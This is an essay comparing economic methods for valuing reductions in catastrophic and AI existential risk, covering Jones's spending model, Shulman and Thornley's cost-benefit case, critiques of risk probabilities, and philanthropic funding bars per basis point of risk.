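Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists would put the value of a statistical life in this group at $10 million. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2025) explains that researchers can estimate this figure by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at what people spend on things like smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wages. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

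A price per life limits how large the stakes can be. At $10 million each, the lives of the 330 million people in the United States are valued at $3.3 quadrillion, and the calculation can't assign a larger loss to any catastrophe. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging," Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. At those odds, an offer to save every American is worth 33 cents, and the mugger can't raise that value by claiming that more lives are at stake.

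This price is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks, however, and may not hold for large ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk may not have $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk. A calculation about extinction therefore has to account for people getting poorer as they pay more.

### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) builds this into a model. He had earlier studied how much risk faster growth would be worth, but here he assumes that AI is coming. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount, but he thinks many experts put the risk from AI at least as high as that mortality rate.

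In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. They should keep adding to safety until the last dollar spent there does them as much good as the last dollar they consume. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this gives

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent, and Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01. He takes 1 percent over two decades as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. He values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 years of average consumption at $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so a country should spend a little under 2 percent of GDP.

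That calculation treats effectiveness and risk as fixed, though both change as spending rises. The full model therefore specifies how spending reduces risk. If x is the share of GDP spent on safety, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax),

where δ₀ is the baseline risk, φ is the part of it that money can remove, and a measures how quickly money removes that part. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, which takes the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The value of life falls from 180 to about 122 years of consumption, because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left in a decade and because the model discounts the future by 1 percent a year. Future generations count for nothing.

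With these values, a is 6.93 and the best x solves

e^(6.93x) = 4.23(1 − x)².

The calculated spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the baseline risk is only 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk.

Optimal spending can also be zero. Jones's approximate test multiplies the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP (0.5), the number of years (10), and what people would pay to remove all the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). If the product is below 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. The baseline product is 3, so a fivefold cut in any of these factors lowers it to 0.6 and makes optimal spending zero. A baseline risk of 0.1 percent also makes optimal spending zero.

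To allow for uncertainty, he ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. Average optimal spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of runs and zero in 33.1 percent. When he raised the maximum risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. These averages don't quite show how much a government should spend, because the best budget in each run is calculated as though the inputs were known, and a government has to choose one budget without knowing them.

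### A problem with the units

The baseline answer looks too high when converted to dollars. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it each year for ten years would cost roughly $134,000 per person. That would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. By the paper's own calculation, even eliminating a 1 percent risk is worth only $100,000 per person.

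I think the cause is a mismatch of units. The model treats the decade as a single period, so spending x means giving up a fraction x of ten years' income. But it still measures the value of a life in years of consumption, which makes survival look ten times as valuable relative to the sacrifice. Jones's slides from August 2025 use the same calibration.

Measuring the value of life in decades of consumption changes the 4.23 in the equation to 0.423. Optimal spending in the baseline then falls to zero, because the first dollar of safety spending buys only about 42 cents' worth of survival. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the optimum is 8.3 percent of GDP. The slides describe spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of GDP, as straightforward to justify. That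 may well be true, but only if the risk is higher than 1 percent or safety spending works better than the baseline assumes.

### Letting future people back in

So far the stake has a ceiling because only people alive today count. Jones also shows how to include future generations, by adding their welfare to the value of surviving. In his example, the future population is the same size as the present one and each future life is worth twice an average American's remaining life. Optimal spending then rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Jones rightly describes this as quite limited altruism, but his model sets no limit on how many future people can be counted.

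The table shows the effect of increasing the value at stake while everything else stays at baseline. These figures come from solving his equation again and do not appear in his paper. The last column corrects the units.

| Value at stake | Optimal share of GDP, original units | Optimal share of GDP, corrected units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0% |
| × 10 | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| × 100 | 60.5% | 39.5% |
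| × 1,000 | 77.5% | 60.5% |
| × 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The share grows much more slowly than the stake because people value each dollar more as they have fewer left, and it can never reach 100 percent. This gives some protection against a claimant, but the answers can still be absurd. At 77.5 percent, Americans would live on less than a quarter of their income for a decade, and the last 17 points of that spending, the increase from the row above, would reduce the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points. Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives is more than a million times the present population, so it would put the country in the bottom row.

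A claimant can do much less to inflate the recommended budget by exaggerating the other inputs. The baseline risk can't exceed 100 percent. Exaggerating how well safety spending works eventually lowers the budget, because a cheap solution needs less money. When Jones raises the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 50 to 80 percent, optimal spending falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent of GDP. Only the value of the future has no upper limit, so the test protects against inflated claims only if analysts leave that value out or fix its weight in advance.

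### What a democracy would pay for

Shulman and Thornley want governments to leave most of the value of future generations' existence out of cost-benefit tests. Their chapter appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection on the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Both take that view seriously, but they think its best-known argument demands too much from the people alive now. According to that argument, it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, so a government should accept extreme sacrifices for even tiny reductions in risk. It might cut Social Security and medical care, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and voters wouldn't keep such a government in office.

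In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes than there is now. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and combine Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. The combined risk is 17 percent per century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if it is spread evenly. On these figures, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

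They propose a ten-year package of measures against all three dangers, costing less than $400 billion, and assume that it lowers the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of 9 billion, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
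- At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test, and about 80 percent of the life-years saved belong to Americans already alive. The pair consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. If they instead value a year of healthy life at $100,000, a common standard in medicine, the benefits in their cautious case are worth $412 billion, and the package barely passes.

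The two papers disagree sharply about how much spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion, or about 1.4 percent of a year's US GDP, would lower it by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of at least 0.1 points, some 20 times as much, although their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war. They defend the figure by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains what the figure means but isn't evidence that it is right.

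A package can also pass on average while much of it fails. Suppose the first $100 billion achieves 0.08 of the 0.1 points and the other $300 billion achieves 0.02. The first part is worth about $517 billion and the second about $129 billion, so a government should buy the first and refuse the second, even though the two together pass. Something like this could easily be true here because the components are so different. The package's itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, including about $176 billion for biodefence measures from a Biden administration budget and $122 billion for a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion.

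The AI part needs far less success to justify its cost. On the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. This difference-making probability is well above Lewis's one-in-a-million threshold. The break-even standard is for the government of a large, rich country, and a philanthropic funder with a fixed budget would have to require much more benefit per dollar.

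The proposal takes future generations into account through what citizens are willing to pay to help them. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government should spend up to $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. Raising the estimated number of future lives from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵² does not raise this limit unless voters then agree to pay more. Persuasion can increase the amount they will pay. In one survey cited in the proposal, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 to 50 percent after a prompt to consider the long-term consequences. However, people's incomes limit how much the amount can rise.

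Critics object that elected leaders may act on moral grounds before the public agrees with them, as some did over slavery, and that losing an election doesn't show a policy was wrong. I find that convincing about what politicians may argue for, but it doesn't set a different limit on how much the present generation should pay. Without one, the reasoning leads back to the higher rows of the table above.

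### What official guidance says

US agencies have had to compare costs and benefits for major regulations since the Reagan administration. The White House budget office tells them how in Circular A-4. The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023 and lowered the main discount rate to 2 percent. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to restore the 2003 edition, which has the 3 and 7 percent rates that Shulman and Thornley use. Under that edition, agencies should estimate the probabilities of uncertain outcomes where they can, and formally analyze uncertainty for rules with effects above $1 billion a year. They therefore count a catastrophe like any other uncertain loss, by multiplying its cost by its probability.

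Discounting limits the stake even if an agency counts people who aren't born yet. At 3 percent a year, an endless future with a constant population is worth about 33 times a single year, and at 7 percent about 14 times, so lives in the distant future add almost nothing to the total. Many philosophers think it is wrong to value people less because they live later, and the 2003 circular lets agencies add a calculation with a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. At a lower rate, a claimant can increase the estimated benefit more by describing a long future.

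The British Treasury's equivalent, the Green Book, includes the risk of catastrophe in its discount rate. The 2022 edition uses 3.5 percent a year for most purposes, of which one percentage point covers the chance that a disaster or upheaval wipes out a policy's benefits or changes them unpredictably. The rate for risks to life and health is 1.5 percent, including the same allowance. The risk of catastrophe therefore reduces the value given to later benefits. Because the rate is fixed, it would not change if a policy made catastrophe less likely, though an analyst could still count the lives the policy saved.

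The test is harder for small countries to pass. Britain has about 69 million people and values a prevented death at around £2 million. If it paid for the $400 billion package alone, the benefit to its own residents would be about £76 billion before discounting, roughly a quarter of the cost. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the bill, since all would gain, but each would still be tempted to let the others pay.

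### Whether anyone knows the probability

Every calculation above needs a probability of catastrophe. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't use the available estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones because physics connects them, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The estimates therefore rest on forecasters' judgement, and forecasters disagree enormously.

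Their main example is a 2022 forecasting tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more.

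A good forecasting record doesn't settle who is right, because ordinary forecasts are very little evidence of how well someone judges rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the fully accurate forecaster is better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study the risk or take up forecasting.

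More recent figures haven't narrowed the range. Much of the discussion in 2025 and 2026 still relies on a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, giving a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The audience at the Harvard event in the title gave a mean of 50.5 percent before it began, which mostly shows how much the estimate depends on who is asked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by named experts from 10–20 percent (Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy). Question wording also matters a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that different descriptions of advanced AI moved researchers' median arrival dates by more than 69 years.

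Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the survey's question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models agreed much more closely than human experts do, but I wouldn't give that agreement much weight. They learned from overlapping collections of text, which include the human debate, so their answers are far from independent.

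This disagreement is large enough to change whether Jones's model supports any spending. If the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is spread evenly up to 2100, it comes to about 0.05 percent per decade, and optimal spending is zero in either set of units. The AI experts' 3 percent becomes about 0.4 percent per decade, which supports spending around 5 percent of GDP in the original units and nothing in the corrected ones. If most of the danger falls in the next ten years, the same forecasts imply a much higher risk for that decade.

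Critics of the essay reply that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid judging the risk, because a government that does nothing is acting as though the risk were low or impossible to reduce. One reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, a claim that is hard to support if nobody can estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the danger is negligible. They also argue that a state owes people an explanation they could accept before it limits their freedom. That is a stronger objection to banning open AI models than to funding research.

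Shulman and Thornley can accept much of this, because their argument often requires only that the risk be above some low level. Even on the superforecasters' figure, their $10 billion for AI would break even by removing about 3 percent of the danger in the coming decade. A precise forecast matters much less for spending that amount than for a budget of 8 or 16 percent of GDP.

But nobody has surveyed experts on whether $10 billion would remove 3 percent of the danger, and the essay's doubts apply more strongly here. Another of its readers noted that evaluating a policy requires an estimate of what it would change, and that for AI it isn't even clear what "doing nothing" means. Companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want products that do what they ask. A forecast of catastrophe already includes some guess about how much of that work will happen and how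 well it will go, so a government can't simply treat the forecast as the risk if it spends nothing, then credit its spending with whatever reduction it hopes for.

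## Funding bars set in dollars per unit of risk

Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate values a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of global catastrophe at $646 billion. On that basis, the US government could pay up to about $65 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point. Hardly any charitable foundation has that much money. A foundation with a fixed budget also has to choose among projects that would all pass the government's test, so it needs to know which reduce the risk most cheaply. Some researchers compare projects by their cost per basis point, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) in the probability of existential catastrophe. A funder's funding bar is the most it will pay for a basis point.

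### Why the stake cancels

Suppose grants A and B would both help to avert the same catastrophe, which would cost V lives. Grant A costs a dollars and lowers the probability of catastrophe by p. Grant B costs b dollars and lowers it by q. Grant A does more good per dollar if

pV/a > qV/b,

and dividing both sides by V leaves

p/a > q/b.

Suppose grant A costs $2 million and lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is $20 million per basis point. Grant B costs $500,000 and lowers the risk by 1 in a million, which is $50 million per basis point. A is the better grant whether V is 8 billion or Bostrom's 10⁵². An applicant who convinces the funder that the future is a trillion times larger gains no advantage, because the value of every rival application rises by the same factor. An applicant could still gain an advantage by overstating how much the grant lowers the risk.

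The size of the stake, V, matters again when the alternative does a different kind of good. Global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, so the $2 million for grant A could save 400 people. Grant A saves V/100,000 people in expectation, which is more than 400 only if V is above 40 million. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so grant A would save far more people per dollar than the charities if it reduces that risk. A project that costs $20 billion per basis point would spend $25,000 for each person now alive that it saves in expectation. That is five times what the charities spend, so the project is better only if the funder also counts people who don't exist yet.

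The stake also doesn't cancel out when catastrophes differ in size. A much-cited forum thread, *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off...* (2021), asks effective altruists ("EA") for a single price per basis point of existential risk and applies it to every danger. Toby Ord's estimate for asteroids is about one in a million this century, or a hundredth of a basis point, so at $100 million per basis point, eliminating the whole risk is worth $1 million. His estimate for climate change is about 1 in 1,000, which makes eliminating that risk worth $1 billion. But a single price doesn't reflect how bad each catastrophe would be. The thread defines an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently leaves the future with less than half the value it could have had. Extinction is twice as bad as an event that only just meets this definition, and a future as bad as the best one is good would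 be four times as bad as that event.

### Three questions about price

In July 2026 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which he had written some years earlier for SoGive, a donor advisory organisation. He argues that people who put a price on risk reduction are often answering different questions.

A funder asking how much to pay to remove a basis point (0.01 percentage points) of extinction risk may want to know what the lives saved are worth. With 8 billion people alive, that reduction saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Sempere suggests valuing a year of life at $50,000 to $100,000 or more, so if each person has 40 years left, the basis point is worth at least $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion. The funder may instead want to know whether the money would do more good in global health. Donors there can save a life for about $5,000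 at best, which values the basis point at $4 billion. A funder who has already decided to work on existential risk needs neither figure and should pay no more per basis point than the best available projects cost.

Sempere thinks that confusing these questions has inflated valuations of longtermist projects. He compares it to buying headphones. He once estimated that a good pair gave him between $6,000 and $100,000 of value in productivity and mental health, and he would probably pay $6,000 if he had to, but excellent headphones cost less than $500. Similarly, a funder who set the bar at $4 billion would approve a project at $1 billion per basis point, even if another offered the same reduction for $25 million.

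His own answer in the 2021 thread was an inflated one. He multiplied 7 billion people by $5,000, divided by a discount rate of 5 percent a year to account for later generations, and took a ten-thousandth of the result, which gave $70 billion. With 10 billion people, $10,000 each and a discount rate of 0.01 percent, the same formula gives $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. The formula appears to count $5,000 for each year of a person's life, although that amount saves a whole life. He noted that these were upper limits of little practical use, since a funder could probably buy the reduction for much less.

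### Sempere's thresholds

His lower figure is the price per basis point at which the people trying to reduce existential risk could eliminate it with the money they have. He puts their funds at $3 billion to $15 billion and the total risk at 7 to 30 percent over roughly the next century. With $9 billion and a risk of 18 percent, for example, they could spend $5 million on each of the 1,800 basis points. His full model gives a mean of $5.4 million, a median of $4.2 million and a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million. He recommends enthusiastically funding anything cheaper than this.

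A higher estimate of total risk lowers this bar, because the same money has to cover more basis points. Doubling the risk to 36 percent halves the bar to $2.5 million per basis point. By this method, a funder who becomes more worried about AI should demand more risk reduction per dollar. More money raises the bar, and Sempere's funding estimate is old. It assumes that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had about $10 billion and might not spend all of it on these risks. A recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions into AI safety and governance within several years. With $50 billion and the same 18 percent risk, the lower figure would be $28 million per basis point.

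For the upper figure, Sempere imagines the largest effort humanity could plausibly make against a threat such as misaligned AI. It would employ 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and cut the risk from 100 percent to zero. The logarithmic midpoints of these ranges are about 32 million people, 16 years and $63,000 a year. An effort of that size would cost $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points of risk removed, which matches the model's median. The model's range is $400 million to $23 billion. Sempere writes that failing to beat this price is "a sign you might be Pascal mugged or grossly inefficient."

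He concedes that a limit on what humanity could spend doesn't logically limit a small donor, who may care more about the future than most people do. His practical argument is that a project this expensive couldn't be scaled up to solve its problem even if everyone on Earth joined in. That argument is reasonable for a large risk but fails for a small one. The asteroid survey described earlier addressed nearly all of its problem for about $100 million. But the risk was only one in a million, so the survey cost at least $10 billion per basis point and misses the $3 billion threshold. The threshold also assumes that the threat is certain. If the risk were 10 percent, the same enormous project would have only 1,000 basis points to remove, at $32 billion each.

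A benchmark that Sempere bases on technical AI safety research falls between these two figures. He assumes that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, and that its 300 to 10,000 members have each worked for 3 to 7 years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year. For example, 2,000 people working for five years at $100,000 a year would cost $1 billion, and if they lowered the risk by 0.4 percentage points, each basis point would cost $25 million. Across his assumptions, the cost per basis point ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of $26.7 million. A project that can't match this benchmark should lose funding to something like MATS, which trains AI safety researchers under experienced mentors.

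Because that range is so wide, the same assumptions give a bar of $7.4 million, $27 million or about $94 billion per basis point, depending on the average used. The mean cost per basis point is about $94 billion because the community achieved almost nothing in a few of the simulated cases. A funder who maximises expected value should instead average the risk reduced per dollar, since that is what the money buys. Sempere's model gives a mean of 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or $7.4 million per basis point.

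The total reduction in risk is a guess. Sempere reasons that it is more than negligible but "definitely" below 5 percent. SoGive noted that the community might have reduced the risk by more than he assumes, with fewer people and shorter careers, which would make each basis point cheaper, but it also suspected that each person costs more. The benchmark also leaves out any harm the community did. Sempere points out that people from the rationalist community, which overlaps with AI safety, were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that drawing attention to AI's power may have attracted less scrupulous developers. He counts only the community's positive effects, on the grounds that technical safety research is relatively harmless. If the harm is large, the community did less good than the model assumes, so the benchmark is too demanding and a funder might reject a useful project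 for failing to meet it.

### Earlier figures, and what a million dollars has to buy

Several earlier prices came from the 2021 thread. The user who started it, Linch, was comfortable paying $100 million per basis point where the estimate was solid, and perhaps $300 million for urgent projects. At $1 billion, Linch leaned against funding a project but favoured researching it. Linch reached these numbers partly by working backwards from a project that people had recently decided was worth funding. In 2022, Linch warned that the numbers were off-the-cuff and that there were more reasons to raise them than to lower them. Oliver Habryka, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for AI safety, gave a gut estimate of $1 billion. Another user, Khorton, multiplied the 700,000 present lives in a basis point by $5,000 per life to get $3.5 billion.

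The largest well-known figure is Open Philanthropy's estimate of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point, which its researcher Ajeya Cotra mentioned in an interview. Participants in the 2021 thread pointed out that this was a deliberately conservative estimate for one programme, research to speed up responses to new pathogens, although people have quoted it as the foundation's bar. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it could spend a very large sum on the long-term future and still do better than in global health. Cotra thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective than that estimate.

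Sempere also cites default settings in a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6 percent. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, which looks like a mistake. If the 0.6 percent means percentage points, the reduction is 60 basis points, at a cost of $133 million to $333 million each.

The table converts the main figures into the reduction in risk that a $1 million grant would have to achieve.

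| Figure | Basis | Price per basis point | What $1 million must buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere, lower | Available money divided by total risk | $5.4 million | 1.9 in 100,000 |
| Sempere, AI safety benchmark (median) | Assumed effect of the whole community | $26.7 million | 3.7 in a million |
| Linch | Judgement about existing grants | $100 million to $1 billion | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
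| Sempere, upper | Largest plausible human effort | About $3 billion | 3 in 100 million |
| Khorton | $5,000 for each present life | $3.5 billion | 3 in 100 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Conservative estimate for pathogen research | $20 billion | 5 in a billion |
| Sempere's 2021 answer | $5,000, with future people discounted | $70 billion | 1.4 in a billion |

Sempere's upper figure is about 600 times his lower one, so many proposals will fall between them. Funders have to decide on those using the benchmark or their own judgement.

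Under a price per basis point, a smaller grant also needs to reduce the risk by less. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), an average of about $43,000 each. To meet Sempere's lower figure, the strictest bar in the table, an average grant needed to reduce the risk by 8 in 10 million, which is below the one-in-a-million chance of success that Lewis defends. The whole $35 million needed to reduce it by about 6.5 basis points, a far larger probability. When someone asked Linch whether a reduction of 1 in 10 million for $100,000 would be as good as a basis point for $100 million, Linch agreed in principle but didn't know how anyone could produce a robust estimate that small.

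### Why nobody can measure the reduction

A medical trial compares patients who receive a drug with patients who don't. A similar trial of existential risk reduction would have to compare groups of worlds. By the usual statistical standards, it would need roughly 140 million worlds in each group to tell a 10 percent risk from a 9.99 percent risk.

Dividing credit is also difficult. If a researcher, a lobbyist and a minister were all necessary for a law that averts a catastrophe, each can claim the whole benefit, and a funder who adds up the claims counts it three times. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide credit fairly based on what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved, but the funder would have to consider still more hypothetical worlds to calculate them. As a rough substitute, Sempere suggests reducing the estimated impact in proportion to the number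 of people or steps that success depends on.

Evaluators can look at intermediate results such as research papers, insights, mentoring or meetings with policymakers, adjusted for quality. They could also compare fellows who barely qualified with applicants who just missed out, pooling several years of applicants to get a larger sample. This would show whether the fellowship helps people's careers, but not how much ten more researchers or one more law would lower the risk. Evaluators have to judge that themselves to compare the two.

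The evaluator can also break a project's route to success into steps and estimate the chance of each. If a research proposal has a 20 percent chance of producing a working method, developers have a 10 percent chance of adopting it, and adoption would lower the risk by 1 percentage point, the expected reduction is 0.02 points, or two basis points. If the project costs $10 million, that is $5 million per basis point, just under Sempere's lower figure. If each of the three estimates were a third as large, the cost would be $135 million per basis point. Sempere warns that evaluators who push this method far enough may stop trusting their own answers. He still prefers it to scoring projects on a checklist, because a project with twice the score need not be twice as valuable. He would use expert intuition only in moderation.

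### How large funders set their bars

Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main funder, Good Ventures. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports a little over $1 billion across all its causes the year before. At Sempere's lower figure of $5.4 million per basis point, spending $1 billion would remove 1.85 percentage points of risk in a year, and repeating that annually would eliminate Ord's entire 10 percent estimate for AI in under six years. Few people expect grants to achieve that, so either Sempere's figure is far too strict for spending on this scale or most of the money goes to projects that don't meet it.

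The foundation has a funding bar. In a discussion under the recruitment post, a commenter named five organisations, including MATS, that he thought could put another $10 million to good use. A member of staff replied that some groups could spend more in ways that do net good, "but not above our ROI bar on the current margin" (ROI is return on investment). The staff member didn't give a number for the bar, and also listed reasons for not giving more that were unrelated to cost-effectiveness, such as charities wanting a wider range of donors and staff having no time to investigate.

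Staff time matters because a new grantmaker is likely to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without one the money usually goes unspent. When staff are scarcer than money, the foundation should consider the risk reduced per hour of their time as well as per dollar. It might sensibly approve a large, simple grant at $30 million per basis point before spending months on a small one at $20 million per basis point.

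*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how the foundation set a funding bar without pricing risk after its assets fell. Staff ranked past grants and divided them into tiers. They then estimated how much they could spend each year if they wanted to exhaust the available capital in 20 to 50 years, assuming that 30 to 50 percent of all funds went to longtermist work. They chose the bar by checking how many tiers this budget would cover and using a good deal of intuition. About 40 percent of the foundation's longtermist spending in the previous 18 months would have qualified. This is an example of the cancellation argument, since staff could compare grants without estimating what saving the world was worth.

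Other funders rely on rankings too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a system in which each adviser specifies how valuable more money would be to each applicant as its grant grows. The funder weights the advisers, and software simulates the resulting allocations. Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka started in 2026, uses the same system and expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Its donors include Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz.

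The Long-Term Future Fund used examples to explain its funding bar. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, it described fictional but representative projects that it would fund at different budget levels, and *The Grant Decision Boundary* did the same for applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected. When the managers closed the fund in 2026, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* attributed its record mostly to the judgement of particular people, and gave this as the main reason not to let a new team use the name. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects most grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to achieve enough to make up for the rest. A donor could therefore judge the new fund only by the average result of many grants, and would still need an estimate of how much the rare successes had reduced the risk.

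Global health funders can be more precise. In November 2025, GiveWell set its threshold at 8 times its cost-effectiveness benchmark, and it can test that number against trials and death rates. Coefficient Giving's staff also do rough cost-effectiveness calculations, and its *How we use AI to speed up our work* describes a tool that drafts them from a grant idea for an investigator to review. For an AI safety grant, the investigator can check the arithmetic and the salaries, but the estimated reduction in risk is still a judgement.

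## Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

A funder who sets a fixed price per basis point values each reduction in risk in proportion to its size. If they would pay $100 million for a basis point, they should also pay $100,000 to lower the risk by 1 in 10 million. Some philosophers think people may treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero, and so would value the smaller reduction at nothing. This looks like the most direct answer to Pascal's mugger, who needs Pascal to give his promise some weight, however little. But a grant involves several probabilities, and whether the cut-off rules out the grant depends on which one the funder applies it to.

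### From a coin game to one in a million

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the rule in 1714 to answer a gambling puzzle now called the St. Petersburg game. In the modern version, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 if it first comes on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected winnings (a half times $2, a quarter times $4, an eighth times $8), and the number of possible tosses is unlimited, so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet the player has a 3 in 4 chance of winning $4 or less, and few people would pay much to play. Bernoulli argued that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls."

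A cut-off makes the sum finite. The chance that the first head comes on the 20th toss is 1 in 1,048,576, so someone who ignores outcomes less likely than one in a million stops counting after 19 tosses and values the game at about $19.

Nobody has found an obvious place to put the cut-off. The philosopher Petra Kosonen lists several proposals in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022). The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because he thought reasonable people ignored that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, because he thought nobody worried about that difference. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton defends ignoring probabilities below a cut-off, a rule he named Nicolausian discounting. He treats 50 tails in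 a row as impossible, which puts his cut-off at around 1 in 2 quadrillion, 200 billion times lower than Buffon's.

Monton thinks each person may choose their own cut-off, within reason. Nicholas Smith argues in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that ignoring tiny probabilities is permissible but not required. Kosonen notes that a personal cut-off is easier to accept for someone's own preferences than for ethics, where the question is which option is actually better. A foundation that spends money for other people's benefit faces the ethical question.

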